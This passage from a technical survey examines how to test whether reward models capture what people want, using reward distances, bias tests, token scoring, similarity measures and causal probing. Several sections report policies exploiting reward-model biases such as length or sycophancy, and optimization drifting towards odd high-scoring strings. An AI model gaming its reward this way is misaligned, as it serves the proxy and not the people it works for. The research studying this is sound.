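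A designer can also lengthen the list of concepts instead of using unnamed channels. But *AnyBottle* (2026) points out that lists of thousands of concepts contain duplicates and are hard to inspect or correct. Its method starts from an existing model and adds concepts a few at a time to cover parts of the input that the model uses but the current list misses. This keeps the list short, but the concepts reflect what the existing model relies on, which may not be what people care about. For example, if a reward depends on the edge of the table, the method would tend to add the edge rather than the laptop.

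## The case for testing the reward's behaviour instead

A reward model's representation affects a policy only through the scores computed from it. If two reward models give every answer the same score, training a policy on either has the same result, however different their representations are. Some researchers therefore ignore the representations and test the scores.

The traditional test is to train a policy on the reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give two reasons to distrust it. The policy may behave badly with a good reward because the training algorithm failed, and it may behave well with a bad reward. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the robot can reach A, nobody notices the mistake. If something blocks A, the robot goes to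 C, the option the person likes least.

### Distances between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions directly, without training a policy. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), ignores differences that cannot change which policy is best. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is one such difference. Another is potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds

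γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount. For example, a robot might earn a bonus for each step towards the table and lose it for each step away. Over a long path, the intermediate terms cancel and only −Φ of the starting state remains, which no choice of path can change.

EPIC removes the shaping by replacing R(s, a, s′), the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, with

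R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. A higher Φ(s) lowers the first term and raises the average by the same amount. The method then correlates the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. If the correlation is ρ, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

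A small distance limits regret, the reward lost under R_A by following the best policy for R_B instead of the best policy for R_A. The regret is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the distance, ‖R_A‖₂ is the typical size of the rewards, and K is the largest factor by which either policy makes a transition more often than the coverage distribution includes it. The bound applies even in environments nobody has tried, provided that the coverage includes the transitions that occur there. But it is loose. With 10 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as large as 400. If γ is 0.9 and every reward is 1 or −1, the bound is 64,000 times the distance, although no two policies can differ by more than 20.

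In experiments, the distance was more informative than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues trained rewards for a simulated object that must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained policies on each reward in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on random movements and on a mixture of random and expert movements. Higher returns are better.

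| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, mixed | Return, same maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
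| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those close to the true reward produced good policies in both mazes. The researchers designed another reward, Mirage, to score misleadingly well on the measure. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movements rarely reached that spot, so Mirage looked closer to the true reward than any learned reward, but a policy trained on it did terribly. The mixed movements got around the wall and revealed the difference.

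EPIC also needs a reference reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a reward trained on a large human dataset as a stand-in, or grouping reward models by distance and trusting the larger groups. The second suggestion is risky if the models in a group share a bias. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC combines states at random, so the learned reward has to score transitions unlike any in its training data, such as an arm jumping across the room. Those scores may be inaccurate.

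Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take the environment into account. Their family of distances ignores scaling and shaping, and also how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes. If a push leaves a cup in one of two places with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 for the two places are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 1. One version removes shaping and this division together by computing

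E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the state the action leads to and V is the total reward to expect from a state under some fixed policy. It then rescales both rewards and measures how far apart they are.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most a constant times the distance, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies under the true reward. For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. EPIC lacks this lower bound, and Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can provide it in every environment. For example, if actions have no effect, all policies do equally well under any reward.

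For the coffee robot, the STARC distance between the owner's reward and the reward based on the edge is zero at the old table but positive in a kitchen where people move the laptop. Designers can estimate the distance from samples, but the samples have to come from the environment where the robot will work.

Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates were much less accurate for a simulated arm with continuous movements. The distance between a reward and a shaped version of it should have been 0 but was estimated at 0.90. The estimate for the reward and its exact opposite was 1.71. These estimates were in the right order, so such estimates may still help to rank rewards.

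### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Nobody has the true reward for a helpful answer, so researchers often test reward models for text on pairs of answers that differ in one attribute. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without the attribute is not enough. If negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, a reward model that penalises typos will appear to penalise negative sentiment.

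*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures an attribute's effect on reward by having a language model rewrite each answer to change only that attribute. The rewriting may also fix typos, so the model then rewrites the result back, and the method compares the two rewrites. Suppose a reward model adds 1 for a positive review and subtracts 0.5 for typos. A negative review with typos scores −0.5 and its positive, corrected rewrite scores 1, so comparing them gives sentiment an effect of 1.5. The second rewrite is negative but still free of typos, so it scores 0, and the difference between the two rewrites is the correct 1. The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are similar in both directions and that their influence on the score doesn't depend on the attribute.

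In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. They compared models' choices with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per attribute. The models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs overall. Reward models disagreed on more than 50% of pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists, which people often liked too. The human votes are essential because a preference for lists is a fault only if people don't share it.

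The training data may explain part of the problem. When only one of two answers used jargon, annotators had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, and a reward model can learn such a slight preference as a rule. Further training on pairs that penalized the exaggerated attributes reduced disagreement with the majority, but only to 32.5%.

Researchers can also find such pairs among real comparisons. One benchmark in *BiasReducer* consists of 1,000 comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. These pairs avoid the side effects of rewriting, but the answers in each pair differ in many other ways.

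For some attributes, the right choice depends on the user. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the values and style of answers in 165,888 comparisons and found that reward models tended to favour secular values and wordy, confident language. With a full profile of the user's preferences, the best models chose the right answer less than 75% of the time, compared with over 99% when they received only the relevant preferences. The higher figure is partly due to filtering, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly under that condition.

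### Scoring every one-token answer

Tests of chosen attributes miss faults that nobody suspects. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, depending on the model) as an answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is.

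One model's lowest-ranked answers were mostly fragments of computer code, but they also included "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear mostly in rejected training examples, so the model learns to penalize the words themselves. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Some answers scored well for both the "best" and the "worst" question, and many scored badly for both, so the models did not treat the two as opposites.

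The researchers then compared the models' rankings with one from a website where over 12,000 people had ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. The average Kendall correlation between the models' rankings and the human ranking was 0.29, so they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. The models agreed more with each other, with an average correlation of 0.55. The human ranking placed "Black people" at about 200, while the models placed it at about 6,600 on average. Some of the disagreement is not due to flaws in the models, because the website's users do not represent the public and saw pictures that the models did not.

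In their 2026 paper on inherited biases, Christian and colleagues measured the difference between reward models that favoured "Love" and those that favoured "Freedom". They used 54 versions of the question and 263 words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", or with communion, such as "friends". Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower.

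The researchers did their own training runs with identical data and settings, using either about 77,000 comparisons from one collection or between 13,000 and 106,000 from another. The choice of collection made little difference. With the first collection, the gap levelled off about a third of the way through training. The Gemma model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama model for words like "families", so each model's scores moved towards the other's but did not match them.

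Another team's two reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although the training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities. A developer looking only at benchmark accuracy could easily miss such a bias.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ between answers that the policy is likely to write:

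variance = ½ · E[(r(y) − r(y′))²],

where y and y′ are two answers drawn from the policy. If the scores are nearly equal, training has little to tell it which answers to make more likely. The researchers proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3). If one reward model separates the policy's answers by a tenth as much as another on the same overall scale, its variance is 100 times smaller, and this minimum time is about 4.6 times longer.

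Experiments testing the theory used ArmoRM as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several imperfect copies of it. Another version kept ArmoRM's ranking of answers, so it was perfectly accurate, but its scores were closer together. Training on this version raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of rounds of training, one imperfect model worked better than ArmoRM itself.

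After one round, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and variance and accuracy combined correlated at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models. High variance does not make a reward trustworthy. In another experiment, the publicly available reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in the true reward. Longer training on an imperfect reward could also lower the true reward.

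The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another. Accuracy can also change with the policy. One of the reward models ranked 76% of benchmark pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy it was supposed to train. A behavioural test therefore has to include the policy's own answers.

### Inputs that nobody tested

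People who prefer to measure representations object that a behavioural test covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Gleave and colleagues accept that any method treating the reward as a black box can predict only what happens on the transitions it visits, as Mirage shows. Even similar inputs can give different results. In the sycophancy tests by Fein and colleagues, one reward model switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one on 12% of questions from one dataset and on 51% of school maths questions.

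Scoring every token covers only one-token answers, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers and 2 quadrillion three-token ones. Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm to look for extreme scores among longer answers. When one model scored answers to what the greatest thing ever is, "LOVE" got 4.6, but a string of asterisks followed by "LIFE." got 9.4.

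Optimization makes untested inputs more important, because it moves the policy towards whatever scores highly. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward that is accurate on a test set may no longer match the true reward after this shift. Fixing the faults that a test reveals may not be enough either. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias can redirect optimization towards others. It cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias towards either length or sycophancy also came to exploit the other.

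Automated searches can widen the tests. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, checked them by altering the answers, and identified six likely biases. Training on pairs that targeted such biases made reward models more robust. But the search could have missed a bias that affected none of the 50 pairs.

Measuring a representation could reveal problems earlier than testing the reward's behaviour. If an encoder barely represents the laptop's position, designers can expect trouble before a policy learns a path over it. But similarity scores and probes also depend on the items someone chose. They have an advantage only if their findings about the encoder hold in more situations than the results of behavioural tests do. Researchers can check this by changing attributes inside the model or by testing rewards built on human-aligned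 encoders in new situations.

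## Can a high similarity score miss the distinctions a reward depends on?

A high similarity score can miss the distinctions a reward depends on, as a small example shows. A cup is either upright or tilted in a kitchen, study, bedroom or hallway, which makes eight scenes. Suppose people judge how similar these scenes are by five features. Four of them represent the rooms, and each is 2 if the cup is in that room and 0 otherwise. The fifth is tilt, which is ½ if the cup is tilted and −½ if it is upright. The squared distance between two scenes is 8 if only the room differs and 1 if only the tilt differs, so the room affects people's similarity judgments much more than the tilt does.

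Encoder A has the same four room features but no tilt feature. Encoder B has the tilt feature but merges the kitchen with the study and the bedroom with the hallway, so it has only two room features, again with values of 2 and 0.

With each feature's mean subtracted, the dot products that linear CKA compares are, for the upright cup in the kitchen:

| Compared with | People | Encoder A | Encoder B |
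|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 3.25 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Kitchen, tilted | 2.75 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Study, upright | −0.75 | −1 | 2.25 |
| Study, tilted | −1.25 | −1 | 1.75 |
| Bedroom or hallway, upright | −0.75 | −1 | −1.75 |
| Bedroom or hallway, tilted | −1.25 | −1 | −2.25 |

The last two rows count twice because each covers two scenes. The squares in the columns add up to 24.5, 24 and 32.5. The other seven scenes give the same sums, so the totals are 196, 192 and 260. Multiplying people's entries by A's and adding up the products gives 24 per scene, or 192 in total. For B, the sum is 16.5 per scene, or 132 in total. Therefore

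CKA(people, A) = 192 / √(196 · 192) = √(192/196) = 0.99,

CKA(people, B) = 132 / √(196 · 260) = 132 / (14 · √260) = 0.58.

Now suppose the reward is −4 times tilt and the room doesn't matter. Encoder A has a similarity score of 0.99, but it gives the upright and the tilted cup in each room the same vector, so no reward head can assign them different rewards. Encoder B has a similarity score of only 0.58, yet a linear head on it with a weight of −4 on tilt reproduces the reward exactly.

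RSA gives the same ranking, with a Spearman correlation with people's distances of 0.66 for A and 0.54 for B. If the owner cared only about keeping cups out of the study, this ranking would be right, because B does not distinguish the study from the kitchen. But neither score depends on which of the two rewards the owner has.

### Comparisons that leave out the reward head

A reward model can be wrong even when its encoder is perfect. On encoder B, a head with a weight of +4 on tilt gives higher rewards to exactly the cups that the owner dislikes. RSA and CKA compare only the encoder's vectors, so they give this reward model the same score as a good one that uses the same encoder.

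*The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves a more general result of this kind. When a linear head learns, the change in its weights depends on the input's representation and the error in the output. Fisher alignment compares these changes for two tasks. It is 1 if the changes follow the same pattern of directions and 0 if they have no direction in common. For any measure that uses only representations, Sweeney constructs two tasks with identical representations and a Fisher alignment of 0, so no formula can convert a CKA score into a Fisher alignment.

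The two tasks in the proof are an extreme case because they share an encoder but have no possible answers in common. The proof concerns only the head, and Sweeney does not claim that CKA is always uninformative. But the problem also arose in an experiment with language models, where the tasks had the same prompts and differed only in their label words. Activations were identical across tasks, so comparing them identified the best task to transfer from only 20% of the time, no better than chance. Fisher alignment identified it 66.7% of the time, but it would not help with the two opposite rewards because it multiplies each gradient by itself, which removes the sign.

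There is also a mathematical argument in favour of similarity. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two representations similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input, and prove that such representations also contain the same information about anything computable from the input, including tilt. The converse is false, since two representations can match on tilt and differ on everything else, as encoder B does. The guarantee requires exact equivalence, so it does not cover encoder A, which scores 0.99. It also establishes only that a suitable head exists, and training may not find it.

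### Why small features hardly affect the score

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) explains linear CKA in terms of linear readouts. For any quantity to be predicted, one can fit the best linear readout from each representation, with a penalty on large weights, and measure how much the two readouts overlap. Linear CKA is the normalized average of this overlap when all quantities are equally likely. Because of the penalty, a feature that varies little produces a weak readout and contributes little to the average. For people's features, the contributions total 196. The three independent differences between the four rooms contribute 64 each and tilt contributes 4, so tilt makes up about 2% of what the score measures.

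Trained networks have similar imbalances. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and both played the same role in the output. But the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one only about 5%, according to the follow-up paper *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

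This imbalance distorts RSA. A network that computed both properties looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one. In some comparisons, two networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to a network trained on easy tasks.

A noise ceiling based on how well individuals match each other can also be distorted. Networks that all solved the same hard tasks matched each other poorly, and a network that could solve only easy tasks matched them better than they matched one another. That network would have exceeded the ceiling without being able to do the hard tasks.

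Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Properties present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though the networks were perfectly accurate on both. This is a concern for rewards because many of the things they should penalize, such as coffee on a laptop, are rare.

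These effects have no simple correction. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report colour, texture and shape. Plain convolutional networks and networks with shortcut connections between layers both learned colour fastest, but the plain networks represented colour most strongly, while those with shortcut connections represented shape most strongly.

Still, the scores' sensitivity to variance can be useful, because new heads also tend to rely on features that explain much of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on their networks' representations, using labels that the easy and the hard property predicted equally well. When both properties were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

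A reward head that relies on large features may learn the wrong rule even if the encoder matches people perfectly. Suppose an encoder has exactly the five human features, so its CKA is 1. In the feedback, the only tilted cup is in the hallway, and it scores 4 points lower than each of the three upright cups in the other rooms. The smallest weights that fit these scores assign about 3.4 points of the penalty to the hallway and 0.6 to the tilt, so the resulting reward would score a tilted cup in the kitchen above an upright one in the hallway. The hallway gets most of the penalty because people's similarity judgments emphasize the room, and the encoder's features match those judgments.

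### High scores without the task variable

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores between Models and Brains*, looked for cases where a high similarity score misses important distinctions. They started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to electrode recordings from monkeys. Along the way, they checked whether a classifier could read task variables from the numbers, such as whether the monkey was supposed to attend to the colour or the motion of some dots.

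In recordings from the frontal eye field, an area involved in eye movements, CKA came close to 1 while the classifier still did worse on the artificial data than on the original recordings. Linear regression without a penalty or held-out data had the same problem. For one set of recordings, the score at which the artificial data encoded the task about as well as the recordings ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 for one set and 0.8 for another. No single threshold therefore defines a good score across measures and datasets. These artificial datasets show how badly a score can mislead, but not how often this happens with networks trained in the usual way.

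Cloos and colleagues also derived how much a score falls if noise replaces one component of a representation. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i, up to a constant. If noise replaces component k, then approximately

CKA = Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σ λᵢ².

In the cup example, the rooms have three λ values of 8 and tilt has one of 2, so replacing tilt with noise lowers CKA only to 192/196 = 0.98. Normalized Bures similarity, which uses the variances without squaring them, falls to 24/26 = 0.92. Angular Procrustes is a transformation of that measure that is more sensitive to small losses near a perfect score. It gives encoder A 0.82, compared with 0.99 under CKA. But it gives encoder B only 0.42, so a designer comparing the two by this score would still choose A.

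*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes a different correction, for networks that contain the same features in different numbers of copies. It argues that one can separate the copies' effect on RSA and CKA from a core geometry that the task requires. Giving the room features a value of 2 affects dot products in the same way as including four copies with a value of 1. With a single copy in all three representations, A's CKA falls to 0.87 and B's rises to 0.67. A still scores higher because there are three independent differences between rooms and only one in tilt.

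### Choosing the best-matching encoder

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether an encoder's score is reliable enough for choosing between candidates. Researchers commonly fit a linear transformation to each model's vectors so that they predict people's choices better, then compare the models' accuracy on new images. Using 20 image models and the THINGS odd-one-out choices, Avitan and Golan examined whether the most accurate model in such a comparison is the one whose representation really underlies the choices.

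Nobody knows the true representation behind human choices, so researchers simulated the participants. They fitted one model to about 4.5 million human choices, added enough randomness to match the level of human disagreement, and used it to generate new choices. They then tested how well 20 models, including the one that had generated the data, predicted those choices. With a few thousand training triplets, the generating model predicted best less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. With 100,000 triplets, it predicted best less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80%.

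The mistakes were systematic. One version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, was often chosen as the best match when another model had generated the data. Models were especially hard to identify when the transformation had changed them a lot. Less flexible transformations made the right model easier to identify but predicted human choices less accurately. For someone building a reward, accurate predictions may be useful even if the original representation was different. But the comparison does not show which encoder had the human distinctions before fitting. Identification is also harder with real human data, because the true human representation is not among the candidates.

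Scores can also change with the images. Ciernik and colleagues (2025) computed the CKA between every pair of 64 image models on each of 23 datasets in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They then correlated the model pairs' scores between every two datasets. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so models that are relatively similar on one dataset tend to be so on another, but with many exceptions. Medical images and photographs of aircraft often gave different results from the rest.

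The relation between similarity and performance also varied across datasets. On datasets with a single kind of subject, such as flowers, models with similar representations had similar accuracy. On ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of object, the relation was weak, and many accurate models had dissimilar representations. The study compared models with each other, not with people, but it gives designers reason to repeat any similarity test on the kind of scenes their reward must rank.

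### Restricting the comparison to relevant pairs

The simplest remedy is to leave out the pairs that differ in irrelevant ways. In the cup example, a researcher could keep only the four pairs of scenes that show the same room, once with the cup upright and once with it tilted. The squared distance within each pair is 1 for people, 0 for encoder A and 1 for encoder B, which makes it obvious that encoder A does not distinguish an upright cup from a tilted one.

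RSA cannot show this result because all four distances are equal and a correlation needs variation. CKA on the two kitchen scenes gives B a score of 1 but is undefined for A because A's centered vectors are all zero. The researcher would have to compare the distances directly, on a scale that is fair to both systems, or use cups that lean at many angles.

The larger difficulty is that the researcher must know that tilt matters and have scenes that differ only in tilt. If the reward also depends on a laptop but no scene contains one, encoder B passes the restricted test whether or not it can represent laptops.

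### Weighting the comparison by the reward

A researcher could instead keep all the scenes and give more weight to what affects the reward. Harvey and colleagues provide a formula for this. If the vector z lists the reward of each scene, and K and L are the two tables of dot products, the overlap between the two best readouts is proportional to

zᵀKLz.

When z depends only on tilt, encoder A's readout is zero and encoder B's is identical to the readout from people's features. After normalization, B scores 1, and A has no readout to compare. Bobu and colleagues' measure ψ agrees if its human features include only tilt, because a linear map can recover tilt exactly from B but not at all from A.

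To use the formula, however, the researcher needs the scenes' true rewards, and approximate knowledge may not be enough. Suppose the researcher thinks that 90% of the variation in reward comes from tilt and 10% from differences between rooms. With those weights, a normalized score is 0.80 for A and 0.71 for B, so the researcher would still choose A, which cannot represent tilt. Harvey and colleagues also describe a worst-case score, based on the quantity on which two representations agree least. It does not require the rewards, but it is zero for both encoders here, even if it considers only quantities that people's features can express, because A lacks tilt and B lacks the difference between the kitchen and the study.

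Weights learned from data can fail to improve the match on new examples. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) reweighted the features of image models to match brain activity, using 55 scenes. On new scenes, the reweighted features had a correlation of 0.092 with brain activity, compared with 0.175 for the unweighted features, and reweighting improved the match in only one of 16 sets of features. The unweighted features still predicted people's ratings of the scenes with a correlation of 0.60, so, like encoder B, they were useful for a judgment despite their low overall similarity.

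*No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) found that reweighting often improved the fit of the model that generated the data, but also improved the fit of its rival. Reweighting therefore did not reliably help tell the two models apart.

### Decision variable correlation

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) compares only the part of a representation that matters for a particular decision. For two categories, such as cats and dogs, the method finds the direction in each representation that best separates them. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, and images near the midpoint are borderline cases. The method correlates the two systems' decision variables separately within each category, so that they do not get a high score just for classifying the images correctly, and then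 averages the results. Qian and colleagues also split each system's neurons or units into halves and use the agreement between the halves to correct for noise.

The paper applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys and to 43 image classifiers. The monkeys' correlation with each other was about 0.57, while the classifiers' average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower correlations with the monkeys (r = −0.70). Systems can thus solve the same task and still differ in which cases they treat as borderline. This difference would matter for a reward that has to rank such cases.

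In the cup example, the categories are upright and tilted. Encoder A has no direction that separates them, so it fails at the method's first step. Encoder B has one, but all upright cups have the same tilt, so there is no variation to correlate within that category. With cups at many angles, B would score 1 if its tilt feature varied with the angle in the same way as people's does.

The method can also lose a feature with little variance before the comparison begins. To make the directions stable, Qian and colleagues reduce each representation to the 25 components with the largest variance. They report that their results were robust to this choice, but in the example, keeping only the three largest components of the human features would remove tilt. A designer has no access to people's internal activations, but an earlier version of the method can estimate the correlation from their choices.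 Both versions require someone to name the categories.

Comparisons along named directions do seem to give some information about generalization. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models on one value at a time, such as a trait from Anthropic's published constitution for its models, and measured how the training changed their adherence to 66 values. They tried to predict these changes from the models as they were before this training. Similarity between the values' written descriptions correlated with the changes at only 0.05. The best methods used the model's activations on responses that supported or opposed each value, and reached a correlation of 0.45, where a perfect symmetric measure would have reached about 0.89. The study compares directions within a model, not a model with people, and it also starts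 from a list of values.

Avitan and Golan suggest searching without such a list by choosing items on which the candidate models disagree. Among an upright cup in the kitchen, a tilted cup in the kitchen and an upright cup in the study, the odd one out is the study scene for encoder A and the tilted cup for encoder B. People in the example would pick the study scene, as A does, because they are judging similarity. If the designer instead asked which scene they liked least, they would pick the tilted cup.

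## Does a reward model use the attributes that can be read from it?

A probe can predict an attribute from a model's representation even if the model does not use that attribute. Researchers therefore call an attribute decodable if a probe can predict it, and causally used if altering it inside the model changes the model's output.

### A sum that a network computes and ignores

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three digits i, j and k and outputs their sum. Its hidden layer has three units,

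h₁ = i + j, h₂ = i + j + k, h₃ = k,

and the output is 0 · h₁ + 1 · h₂ + 0 · h₃.

The network's output depends only on h₂. Yet a probe that copies h₁ recovers i + j without error, and another probe recovers k from h₃. Someone who saw only these probe results might wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third.

Geiger and colleagues expose this by exchanging activations between inputs. With the digits 1, 2 and 3, h₁ is 3 and the output is 6. With 4, 5 and 6, h₁ is 9. If a researcher copies this 9 into h₁ while the network processes 1, 2 and 3, a network that added the third digit, k, to h₁ would output 12, but this one still outputs 6. Both networks give the right sum for every input when no activations are exchanged, so comparing their answers alone would not distinguish them.

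A reward model could similarly encode correctness but score answers by their length without anyone noticing. If correct answers tend to be longer, a correctness probe and a test of the model's rankings would both give good results.

### Removing an attribute

Exchanging activations is simple when an attribute has its own unit, but attributes usually spread over many. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove an attribute from the whole vector and measure the damage. They train a linear classifier to predict the attribute and then delete the direction it relies on. For a direction p of length 1, this changes a vector h to

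h′ = h − (p · h)p.

For example, if p is (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Other directions may still carry the attribute, so the researchers train a new classifier on the changed vectors and delete its directions too. They repeat this until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and checked how well BERT could still predict words. Deleting any direction from a vector can make predictions worse, so for comparison they also deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

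| Attribute | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | Word accuracy after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
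| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Deleting part-of-speech information harmed word prediction much more than random deletion did, so part of speech clearly matters for predicting words. A probe could also easily read the start of a phrase, with 85% accuracy against 59% for always guessing the more common label, but deleting that information did no harm. Across the six attributes, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the harm from deletion was close to zero.

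These numbers need to be compared with the random deletions. BERT could hardly predict any words without grammatical relations, but deleting 738 random directions was almost as damaging. In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the deleted attribute and retrained its final step. Word accuracy recovered to 93% or more for five attributes but only to 74% for grammatical relations, which means that deleting grammatical relations had also removed other information.

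If deleting an attribute does not hurt the model's performance, this shows only that later layers do not need it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. This matters less for a reward head that reads the last layer directly, because the only step left is the head's weighted sum.

Correlated attributes are a bigger problem. A classifier trained at the old table to detect closeness to the laptop would also detect closeness to the edge, so deleting its direction would change the score whether the reward head used closeness to the laptop or to the edge.

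### Patching activations

Geiger and colleagues' exchange is a form of activation patching, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as the basic tool for testing causal hypotheses about a network. A researcher chooses a clean input that produces some behaviour, a corrupted input that doesn't, a place in the network, and a number that measures the behaviour. The researcher then runs the network on the corrupted input, but with the activations at that place copied from the clean run. The usual patch score is

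(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose a reward model gives a correct solution a score of 3 and a copy with a wrong final step a score of 1. If patching one layer raises the wrong solution's score to 2.5, the patch score is 0.75. The patch score is negative if patching lowers the wrong solution's score below 1, and greater than 1 if patching raises it above 3. The textbook recommends combining patching with deletion, patches of unrelated activations as controls, and tests on new inputs.

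*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching and deletion can disagree even when both work as intended. Suppose answer A scores 1 point below answer B because two components each lower A's relative score by 0.5. On another prompt, each component raises it by 1. Deleting one component leaves A behind by 0.5, so the ranking doesn't change and neither component looks necessary. Replacing one component's value with its value from the other prompt puts A ahead by 0.5, so each component looks sufficient to reverse the ranking.

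### Complete and selective interventions

Conclusions from any such experiment depend on what the intervention did to the representation. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, say an intervention should be complete, meaning that it fully changes the target attribute, and selective, meaning that it leaves other attributes unchanged. They measure both properties with additional probes, trained on separate data in which the attributes are independent.

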